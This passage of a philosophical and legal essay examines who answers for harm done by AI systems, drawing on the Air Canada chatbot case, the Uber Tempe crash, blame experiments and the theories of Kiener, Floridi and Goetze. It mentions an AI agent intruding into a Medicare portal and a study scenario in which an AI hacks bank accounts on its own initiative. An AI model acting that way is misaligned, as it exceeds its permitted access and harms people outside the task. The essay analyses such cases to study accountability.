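Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, summarized this as in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable, and reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and he ordered the airline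 to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Companies are generally liable for what their human staff tell customers in the course of their work, so showing that somebody else gave the bad advice wouldn't have been enough.

The ruling has limited reach. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the facts were easy because a customer relied on information from a company's own website, and the company could have checked it. Some statutes now rule out the defence that the AI acted by itself, but it is harder to say what reasonable care requires when an agent harms a stranger through a series of steps that nobody planned.

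### The case for one named owner

A company could instead put one person's name on record before an agent starts work and make that person answer for what the agent does. People harmed by the agent would know whom to contact without learning which firm trained the model and which connected it to the internet. The named person would have a strong reason to ask awkward questions before launch. In the Medicare case, a named owner would have wanted to warn Services Australia early, because they would have had to explain any delay.

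A named owner also helps with the problem of many hands. Someone who agreed at the start to answer for the whole project can't avoid responsibility by saying that the harm was mainly other people's doing.

Aviation has followed this approach for decades. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over how it operates. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reports that courts have consistently upheld the rule. The rule is fair to pilots insofar as they really have that authority. A pilot who doesn't trust the aircraft, for example, can refuse to take off. The owner of an AI agent would need similar powers to delay a launch, cut off the agent's access or stop a run, and enough time and information to use them, because otherwise the company has only chosen in advance whom to blame.

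### The moral crumple zone

Elish thinks pilots no longer have the control the regulation assumes. Software flies a modern airliner for most of the journey, but the pilot remains responsible for all of it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, where a person with little real control takes the blame for a system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

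Her aviation case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. The two pilots at the controls were fairly junior and had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses. One of them pulled the nose up, although pilots recover from a stall by pushing it down. The other pushed it down, but the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The plane reached such an extreme angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the tubes froze.

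French investigators cited the crew's responses along with training, communication and feedback from the plane's systems. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had started replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots also push blame towards the crew. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The one on flight 447 met that standard, so officially only the pilot could have malfunctioned.

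Elish sees the same pattern at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. News reports blamed "human error", and the operators had shut off the emergency cooling pumps. But they had to infer the cooling water level from a different tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

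Elish chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so we can't infer from them how often operators are blamed unfairly. In another case she describes, the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, lawsuits and news reports targeted the manufacturer, not the technicians who ran the machine. The accidents became public almost two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced them to the software. This suggests that moral crumple zones form most easily just after a dramatic accident, when reporters know little beyond who was at the controls.

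People in a moral crumple zone can be at fault. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. She objects that accounts of the crash focused almost entirely on their mistake.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Someone who supervises an AI agent is in a position closer to that of Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver of an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Her job was to take over if the system failed. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The authorities say Vasquez was looking down and streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the show played on another phone, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported.

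Vasquez was the last safeguard, and Uber had weakened the others. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. According to federal investigators quoted in Fortune (2019), the software was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour (Meyer, 2019) and was relying on the driver to intervene. Its test team had no formal safety plan. Streetsblog, citing Bloomberg, reported that Uber had cut the number of test drivers from two per car to one five months before the crash.

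The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It also listed four contributing factors: Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers, weak state regulation, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

Only Vasquez faced criminal consequences. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) took the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, and found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, after which the felony could be reduced to a misdemeanour. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and ended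 its testing in Arizona. It later told investigators that its updated software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact.

Vasquez was partly responsible. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, and a driver who was watching might well have stopped in time. But her lawyer had a point when he said that a crash was bound to happen eventually with no second employee in the car. Decades of research on automation have found that people's attention drifts when a machine does most of the work. Uber could have planned for this by putting a second person in the car or turning the automatic braking back on, neither of which Vasquez could do.

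If Uber had wanted one named owner for its test programme, it should have chosen a manager who could do both. That manager would have had much more to explain than Vasquez, but Vasquez would still have had to explain why she wasn't looking at the road.

### Whom do people blame?

Elish's argument is partly about how the public reacts to accidents, which psychologists can test. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.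 They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

The table gives the average blame ratings for several versions of the story.

| Version of the story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack (first study) | 45 | 78 | not in the story |
| The same, and the user wants the money for a political campaign | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
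| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| User only mentions his campaign, AI decides to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| AI asks for money, user decides to hack | 94 | 26 | not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer hadn't tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hack, developer knew of the danger and released the AI anyway | 88 | 49 | 78 |

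In the first study, participants rated the AI system much higher than the user both for causing the losses (80 against 42) and for blame (78 against 45). The effect sizes were 0.78 for causing the losses and 0.66 for blame. An effect size here is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied from person to person, and psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the user ordered the hack, participants rated the user higher instead, with a blame gap of 39 points and an effect size of 0.96.

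Participants therefore cared a lot about who had decided to hack the accounts. But they held humans to a stricter standard. An AI system that chose to hack after a vague request got a blame rating of 74, while a human who made the same choice after the same request from an AI got 94.

People blamed the developer heavily in both versions that included one, and the developer's presence seemed to reduce the blame on the user. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell from 50 to 36 and his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 38, both drops of about 0.4 standard deviations. His rating for foreseeing the outcome fell from 42 to 25. These drops are surprising because the new story also gave people a new reason to blame the user, who went grocery shopping while the AI ran unsupervised. The AI system's ratings didn't change significantly.

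However, the evidence that the developer's presence caused the drop is fairly weak. Carro and Lagnado compared separate groups of people, and the AI's blame also fell slightly, from 74 to 68. They directly tested whether the gap between the user's and the AI's ratings had changed, and found no significant change for cause, blame or foreseeability. The two stories also differed in that only the earlier one mentioned the user's political campaign. The first study left out the campaign too, and its user got 45 for blame, which makes the drop to 36 look smaller.

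In their last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user made the same vague request as before, but his average blame rating was only 28. The campaign was missing from this story too, but 28 is well below the 45 in the first study. If this result holds up, a lawyer could reduce the blame on a client just by describing the same system as several parts.

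Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people blame machines more than humans. As Carro and Lagnado summarise, people blamed self-driving vehicles more than the humans involved, but in a farming scenario they blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision. Another experiment found that seeing an AI as having a mind made people blame it more and hold the human less accountable. This supports the worry that treating AI systems as responsible could shield people from accountability.

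### Do these findings tell us who should answer?

Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants kept holding humans responsible even when the AI acted autonomously. But people can blame someone who doesn't meet the conditions for being responsible, so the participants' ratings can't establish whether there is a gap. In one version, the user told the AI about his political plans but asked it for nothing, yet participants gave him 49 out of 100 for blame, which seems more than he deserves. A rating like this could equally be evidence of a moral crumple zone or evidence that there is no gap.

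The findings are more useful for predicting how people will react to real cases. Courts often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a harm, so jurors may show the same tendencies. A regulator might therefore ask investigators to look into the developer's testing before the public decides to blame the user or the AI. These predictions are tentative, because the participants judged an invented crime from a few paragraphs that told them exactly what everyone had done. After a real incident, the parties would argue about those facts.

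Carro and Lagnado also didn't ask who should explain the hack to the bank's customers, repay them or prevent another hack. A participant could give the AI system 100 for blame and still think its developer should do all three.

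## How can several parties each be responsible for the same harm?

In Carro and Lagnado's story about a developer that hadn't tested its AI system properly, the average blame ratings for the user, the AI and the developer add up to 186. The total could exceed 100 because participants rated each party separately, but people often think about blame this way outside experiments too. If two people rob a house together, for example, each is responsible for the whole burglary. Kiener uses a similar idea to argue that when an AI system causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people, rather than too few, as is commonly feared.

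### The lorry driver

Kiener calls his theory strict moral answerability. On this theory, a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it (the causation clause).
2. The person already had a duty to guard against that type of harm (the obligation clause).

Neither clause mentions fault. Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver caused the death, and every driver has a duty to guard against hitting people, so he has to answer to the child's family although he did nothing wrong. Kiener thinks this holds even if the family already knows he was driving carefully, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

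To explain why a blameless driver owes anybody anything, Kiener starts from a claim by the legal philosopher John Gardner. Gardner held that a reason to do something remains when a person fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified, and that it then becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.

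The driver is a harder case than the parent, because he did drive carefully and so met his duty. Kiener replies that the precautions failed to achieve their aim. This seems right, since the driver took care because children's lives matter, and that reason still applies when a child dies anyway.

Kiener then asks what the next best thing would be. If the driver shrugged and said that the accident was bad luck and nothing to do with him, most people would find that callous. The disrespect he expressed would also harm the family further, which philosophers call expressive harm. He avoids this by answering the family's questions.

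Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. He offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do after the accident, but there are others. Perhaps the driver should talk to the family out of ordinary decency, though they have no right to demand it. If they asked and he refused, he would be unkind on this explanation, but on Kiener's he would wrong them.

### How answerability differs from blame and strict liability

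The family can demand an answer before anyone knows whether the driver was at fault, and often they ask in order to find out. If he was texting, blame becomes appropriate. Kiener goes further and suggests that once people have a fair practice of answering to one another, it's unclear why they would also need blame when the answers reveal no fault. This won't satisfy everyone who believes in responsibility gaps. Sparrow, for example, wanted somebody to be responsible for deaths in war in a way that could justify punishment, and a general's honest explanation doesn't make the general responsible in that way.

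Under strict liability, a court can convict people or make them pay however careful they were. For example, it might fine a butcher for selling meat that he had no way of knowing was bad. Under strict answerability, by contrast, proof of care can be enough on its own to clear the driver of blame.

Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws a closer legal comparison, with reverse burdens of proof in criminal law. Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime, but in England, for instance, someone who carries a knife in public has to show a good reason for having it, even if they have done nothing wrong.

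On Kiener's theory, Australia can demand an answer from OpenAI about the Medicare intrusion without first deciding what it should have foreseen, because OpenAI ran the agent and had a duty to keep it out of other people's files. Foresight matters later, when Australia judges whether OpenAI's answer is good enough for it to avoid blame.

### The autonomous vehicle

Kiener next imagines a fatal accident with a self-driving vehicle and considers the people who worked on it or used it. The table lists the duties he assigns them. The questions are examples of what a bereaved family might ask.

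| Party | Duty to guard against a crash | A question from the family |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Build in backups and fail-safes for unexpected conditions | What was the car meant to do when its sensors disagreed? |
| Quality assurance team | Test thoroughly, including unusual situations | Did you ever test it in fog? |
| Regulatory compliance officers | Keep safety rules up to date with the technology | Did the standard cover this kind of failure? |
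| User-experience designers | Make the system's status and risks clear to the user | Why was there no louder alarm? |
| Safety consultants | Assess rare dangers as well as typical ones | Had you considered two systems failing together? |
| Executives | Give safety enough weight against commercial goals | Did anyone ask for more time before the launch? |
| User | Stay within the prescribed limits and be ready to take over | What were you doing just before the crash? |

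Each party contributed to the accident and had a duty to guard against such accidents, so Kiener holds that each must answer for the death. He calls this an abundance of responsibility.

The causation clause is harder to apply when there are many contributors. Kiener describes three versions of a crash involving Carol, who develops the vehicle's software, and Dan, who uses it. In one version, an anomaly in Carol's software and an unlucky choice of settings by Dan each make the car accelerate, and either would have been enough to cause the crash. Both must answer for it in full. In another, a glitch in Dan's settings causes the crash, but if it hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Here only Dan answers for the crash, because Carol's system played no part in it. This is lucky for Carol, although Kiener's theory allows people to ask her about the faulty backup itself.

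Kiener thinks accidents with AI usually resemble the remaining version, in which two factors together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol's software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds the car up. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, the tyres slip and the car crashes.

The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that people in such cases are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution. Kiener objects that she confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. Two gunmen whose bullets kill a man only in combination don't each cause half a death. Kiener accepts that responsibility can come in degrees, but says answerability is all-or-nothing. A smaller contribution may weaken Dan's duty to answer, or make it fair to ask Carol first, but doesn't remove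 the duty.

### Full answers and shares

Baum and colleagues call responsibility shared when each party is fully answerable for the whole harm. It is distributed when each party is answerable for only a fraction of the harm. Kiener defends shared responsibility by citing the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says responsibility isn't a pie that people cut into smaller slices as more of them join in. A party can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, and isn't excused because someone else also did wrong.

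Shares of responsibility are also hard to agree on. In 2016, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay began producing racist messages after talking to users. Coeckelbergh discusses an analysis that held the designers, the developers and those who decided to release the bot mainly responsible. He isn't sure why the users should be a lot less responsible. But we can ask all of these people for answers without first deciding each one's share.

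Compensation is different because it has to be paid in definite amounts. Suppose a bank's AI agent loses $100,000 of a customer's savings, and a court finds the bank 70% responsible and the developer 30%. If each owes only its share and the developer has gone bankrupt, the customer loses $30,000. Under joint and several liability, each is liable for the whole loss, so the customer can collect all $100,000 from the bank, which can then try to recover the developer's share.

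Shared answerability fits this arrangement well but doesn't prove that the arrangement is right. The customer could reasonably expect two full explanations, but not $200,000 in compensation. Baum and colleagues therefore treat compensation as a separate question, and say only that their theory identifies parties people can bring claims against. Those claims may fail. Kiener allows the lorry driver to avoid paying damages by showing that he took care. A family could therefore hear good answers from everyone listed in the table and still receive nothing, unless insurance or a strict legal rule covered the loss.

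Parties could also bear different consequences for the same harm. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes assigning different forms of accountability to different parties. If an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, the company that designed it might compensate the victims, while the commander who deployed it loses the chance of promotion. This could stop each party from arguing that someone else has already been held accountable. But how to assign consequences is a political decision, and it doesn't settle who owes the victims an explanation.

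### Answering for what nobody could have prevented

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver has anything to answer for. On his view, people answer for what reflects their judgement, and a driver who did everything right has no bad judgement to defend or correct. Baum and colleagues also report his more specific objection that, to answer for something, a person must have had both the ability and the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. The driver had no such opportunity because he couldn't have foreseen the child.

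Kiener replies that "opportunity" has two meanings. The driver had no chance to respond at the moment of the accident, but he had earlier chances to check his brakes and keep his speed down. These precautions are meant to avoid hitting people, so he was already responding to the reasons against running over a child before any particular child appeared. Similarly, OpenAI didn't need to foresee a break-in at the Medicare portal to restrict what its agent could access.

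*A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* describes a common intuition that people are responsible for an outcome only if they were involved in bringing it about and their involvement was avoidable. This condition is also ambiguous, because whether someone's involvement was avoidable depends on which of their choices we consider. Although the driver couldn't avoid hitting the child, he could have avoided driving that day.

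Kiener's reply succeeds against the claim that the driver had no opportunity at all, but it also limits how many people can be responsible. A contractor who labelled a few thousand training images may have contributed to a crash without having a chance to take precautions against crashes. Kiener simply assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI shares a general duty to guard against its normal risks. This assumption is doubtful for people with no say over safety, and without it fewer people must answer for the crash.

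Shoemaker could also accept everything said about precautions and say that the driver answers for how he drove, not for the death. With one driver, the distinction hardly matters, because the family would ask the same questions. It matters more with seven parties, because if each answers only for whether they did their own job properly, no one answers for the death.

### Does everyone answering mean that no one does?

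Giessler (2026), in *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, summarises Luciano Floridi's idea of "responsibility evaporation". It is a recent version of Nissenbaum's worry about many hands, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* extends to machine learning. On this account, when an agent causes harm, the user wanted the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the agent but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system but didn't design this behaviour. All three are responsible, but responsibility is spread too thinly among them to serve its purpose.

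Zimmerman's point answers the objection as a claim about what each party owes, because that claim assumes responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided among the parties. The objection is more convincing as a prediction about how people will behave, since a developer who knows that six others must also answer may hope that the family asks one of them instead.

The answers can also all be true without explaining the harm. In the foggy crash, Carol can truthfully say that her software passed its tests, and Dan that his tyres were legal. The family still wouldn't know why the car crashed, because several contributions combined to cause it. Kiener allows very short answers, but seven of them don't explain how the contributions combined, so somebody has to find that out.

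Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to approach the party with the higher degree of responsibility first. But he accepts Bernstein's point that degrees depend on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, people who are jointly necessary for a crash bear less responsibility than people who could each have caused it alone. If it means making a difference to whether the crash happens, they bear more. On the second view, Carol and Dan also seem equally responsible, because the car wouldn't have crashed without either of them. Degrees of causation therefore don't clearly show whom to approach first in the kind of case Kiener considers most common.

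Baum and colleagues call the order of demands a question of governance, and think it is easier to settle than finding a responsible party where none exists. This may be too optimistic when the parties belong to separate companies. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out that networks of developers with no clear hierarchy often build automated cars, which makes it hard to establish in advance who is in command.

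It would be more practical to first question whoever put the system into use and has the records, whether or not they contributed most to the harm. Services Australia, for example, should question OpenAI before any tool supplier, because OpenAI had the logs of the agent's run. OpenAI would then have to refer any questions it couldn't answer to the other parties, and questioning it first wouldn't excuse them.

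Kiener argues that an abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma, because making everyone answer for the harm is impractical, but singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. In a responsibility gap, people lack the responsibility they want, whereas with abundance, he writes, "we cannot use what we have".

The second half of the dilemma seems stronger for blame and punishment than for answering. Arizona's decision to prosecute only Vasquez looks unfair, but few people would have complained if investigators had merely questioned her first. Answering becomes a serious burden when it takes months or ruins a reputation, so a fair procedure would have to limit that burden.

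Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have both argued that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do. Critics object that a declaration can't create responsibility from nothing. Kiener's newer theory avoids this objection because the volunteer was already answerable, and the declaration only permits others to single that person out without injustice. His 2025 book draws on a similar practice in international law, where a state can waive its immunity and let a foreign court hear a claim against it. This would work well for a company that volunteers, but badly for a junior employee whose manager asks her to "own" the problem, because she could end up in a moral crumple zone, having formally accepted the blame.

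### Floridi's faultless responsibility

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, reached a similar conclusion by considering instead harms that come from individually morally neutral actions. If Alice means to cause one thing and Bob another, and the two together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that either meant to cause the disaster. An ethics based on intentions will therefore overlook the harm. Floridi proposes starting from the people or environment affected and asking whether they are better or worse off.

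Luciano Floridi compares society to a neural network, in which many small interactions between nodes produce one output. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* describes the first steps of his method, which are to identify the harmful outcome, identify the network that caused it, and send responsibility back through that network. Unless something overrides this, every causally relevant agent becomes fully responsible, whatever it intended.

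Floridi loosely adapts the last step from backpropagation, a procedure for training neural networks. In backpropagation, connections that contributed more to an error generally receive a larger correction, whereas Floridi's method makes every node fully responsible. He also borrows from strict liability and from the logician's idea of common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Presumably, people who all know beforehand that they will be responsible have a reason to watch one another.

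More parties are responsible under Floridi's theory than under Kiener's, because Floridi's has no obligation clause. In the Medicare case, they might include the firm that supplied OpenAI's internet connection, and even software, because Floridi counts some programs as agents. This suits his purpose of changing how a whole network behaves, since an engineer who wants to prevent another intrusion should look at every point where a change might help. But for someone who wants an answer from those responsible, a longer list makes the dilution problem worse, and most of the parties on it would have nothing useful to say.

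### Goetze's moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that often nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that the professionals who built it must take responsibility anyway. Goetze compares them to parents whose child angrily pours gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. The parents didn't do it, but everyone expects them to apologise and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would misunderstand what it is to be a parent.

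Goetze explains this by moral entanglement, which arises when it's unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Parents raise their child, so their choices partly shape how the child behaves. Engineers likewise choose the training data and the reward function, and decide when training is finished. When the system harms someone, the engineers should do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologising, explaining what happened, offering compensation where possible and correcting the system. Goetze adds that they can take some credit when the system does good, which Kiener's theory doesn't cover because it concerns only harm.

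Goetze thinks the lorry driver is entangled with his own past self, because he can't be sure what he might have done differently. If a dashboard camera proved that no driver could have stopped in time, most of that uncertainty would disappear, but Kiener would still say that the driver owes the family an answer. Kiener's theory seems better here, because the family's wish to hear from the driver doesn't depend on doubts about his braking.

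Goetze also makes the strength of the duty depend on how central the connection is to a person's identity. Parents usually have stronger duties than citizens, for instance, because being a parent matters more to who they are. Oddly, this might mean that an engineer devoted to building AI agents has to apologise for what the agents do, while a colleague who did the same work only for the salary merely has some reason to. Services Australia shouldn't need to know how either engineer feels about the job, and it has no way of finding out.

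## What counts as meaningful human control?

It makes sense to ask people to prevent a harm only if they have some influence over what causes it. Kiener's lorry driver can check his brakes, for example, and Goetze's engineers can retrain their system. Meaningful human control is supposed to be enough such influence. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and researchers now also apply it to cars, surgical robots and hiring software. "Meaningful" is the hard part to define, because almost every system has a person somewhere near it, and that alone doesn't give the person enough influence.

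### A person in the loop

One common proposal is to keep a human "in the loop", which usually means that someone must approve the system's actions or can stop them. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso et al., 2024) recounts an early objection. A soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him to is in the loop, but he doesn't control the weapon in any serious sense if he has no idea whether the computer is right.

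Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe several ways a person can be present without being in control. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may lack the information to judge what is happening. Some people have influence and information but can't react properly in the circumstances, or misunderstand what the system can do. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* adds that people can lose the ability to steer a system while remaining legally liable for it.

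Meaningful human control doesn't always require a person in the loop. A bank manager who sets a time lock on a vault controls who gets in overnight, even while asleep. In the weapons debate, some critics have demanded a human decision shortly before each attack. Roorda replied that commanders can keep control by planning properly and using a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance in time and space. But they think Roorda trusts existing procedures too much, because a procedure can require commanders to assess a weapon's software even when they aren't able to.

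More human control can also make things worse. As Abbink and colleagues point out, a self-driving car can't be drunk.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on a theory of free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what sort of control people need over their actions to be morally responsible for them. They held that people can be responsible even if everything they do has ordinary causes, in their brains and elsewhere. This makes the theory useful for thinking about machines, because if responsibility required a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a machine might destroy responsibility for it.

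Fischer and Ravizza called the control they had in mind guidance control, and it has two conditions:

1. The mechanism that leads to the action is moderately responsive to reasons. In a good range of situations it would recognise strong reasons to act differently, and at least sometimes it would act on them.
2. The mechanism is the person's own. The person has taken responsibility for it, which means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that other people may react to them for this, and having good evidence for both beliefs.

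An agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone in the street needs help may fully recognise the reason to go out, but they fail the first condition because the phobia prevents them from acting on it. A brainwashed person might respond to reasons intelligently and still fail the second, because someone else has determined how they weigh them. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knowingly chose to rely on it.

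Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system, like the coin, as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. They adapt both conditions, calling the first tracking and the second tracing.

### Tracking

A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour depends on them, meaning that it would have behaved differently if the relevant reason had been different. It isn't enough that the system happened to do what people wanted.

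This test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. For Nozick, someone who correctly believes it is raining knows it only if they wouldn't have believed it if it had been dry, and would still have believed it in other situations where it was raining. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the idea with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

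An autonomous weapon under meaningful human control would have to track both facts and reasons. It would have to detect any children at the target and hold its fire if their presence removed the commander's reason to attack. Since no system gets this right every time, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a threshold that varies with the setting. For example, a robot in a hospital should be more sensitive to signs of distress than one in a shop. They also require people to be able to demonstrate and verify the tracking, so a developer's confidence in its product is weak evidence of control.

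Engineers can sometimes meet the condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that handles cyclists badly can still track the reasons that matter if it has its own lane and never meets a cyclist. Likewise, a company that doesn't trust an agent with private files can block the agent's access to them.

Tracking doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. In their view, she has deliberately carried out an unlawful attack and is clearly culpable.

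### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who satisfies two demands:

1. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use might have.
2. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to satisfy both demands. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses well but regard its use as the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon is outside meaningful human control and that there is a responsibility gap.

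The first demand is hard to meet. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can follow the laws of war in that particular place, whether anyone could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could take it over. Failure to meet the second demand can be harder to notice, because people who rely on computers may come to feel less responsible for the results. Training can help people meet both demands.

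Tracing is meant not only to find someone to blame for a harm but also to make sure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent it. For instance, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He can't inspect every part himself, so the designers have to make such checks possible. If they don't, responsibility for an accident may trace back to them.

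### The dual-mode car

People usually have several reasons for wanting the same thing. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering these reasons on a scale. In their example, which Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, a car steers right because its driver wants to leave the highway. She also wants to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Her intention to steer right is a proximal reason, simple and close in time to the action. Her wish to do well at work is a distal reason, more general and further away.

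Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to dual-mode cars, which can drive themselves or let a person drive. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells one of their stories. Lucy is on her way home and asks to take the wheel, and the car lets her. A few minutes later its sensors detect an obstruction in the road, and Lucy isn't slowing down. The car follows a simple rule:

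1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

Lucy's wish to drive now conflicts with the more distal reason of safety, so the car takes over again and avoids a collision. On this account, the car stays under meaningful human control even though Lucy is no longer steering, because it responds to a reason that matters more than her wish to drive.

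However, the rule lets any distal reason block a more immediate one. If Lucy wanted to stop for chips but also had a long-term plan to lose weight, the car would not stop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio avoid this by leaving open which distal reasons a car should track, and they expect reasonable people to disagree about it. Few people would want a car to enforce their diets, but safety and traffic law are obvious candidates.

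### Four properties that engineers can aim for

An engineer can't build a system from the instruction to "track human reasons". In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore worked out four properties that are more practical. One of their two main examples is hiring software that scores candidates' video interviews on facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody gets an explanation of the scores.

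| Property | What it requires | What it might mean for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain | People define where the system can work and where it ought to work, and it stays within those limits | The employer decides beforehand whether scoring facial expressions is acceptable at all |
| Compatible representations | The people and the AI have accurate enough pictures of the task and of one another's limits | The employer, the candidates and the software mean the same thing by "competence" |
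| Ability and authority | The people who are responsible can actually control the system | The hiring manager has the time and information to overrule a score |
| Explicit links | People know they are responsible when they make a decision with moral consequences, and others can find that decision later | A record identifies who set the pass mark and why |

Makers of self-driving cars specify the roads and weather in which a car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this idea with the moral domain, which covers where a system ought to operate. For example, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but that isn't an acceptable use.

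The property about ability and authority comes down to an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A driver may have full authority to take over an automated car but little ability to do so if the car warns her at the last second, or if years of automated driving have left her out of practice. By this standard, Uber expected too much of Rafaela Vasquez, who had the authority to brake in Tempe but limited ability to stay alert.

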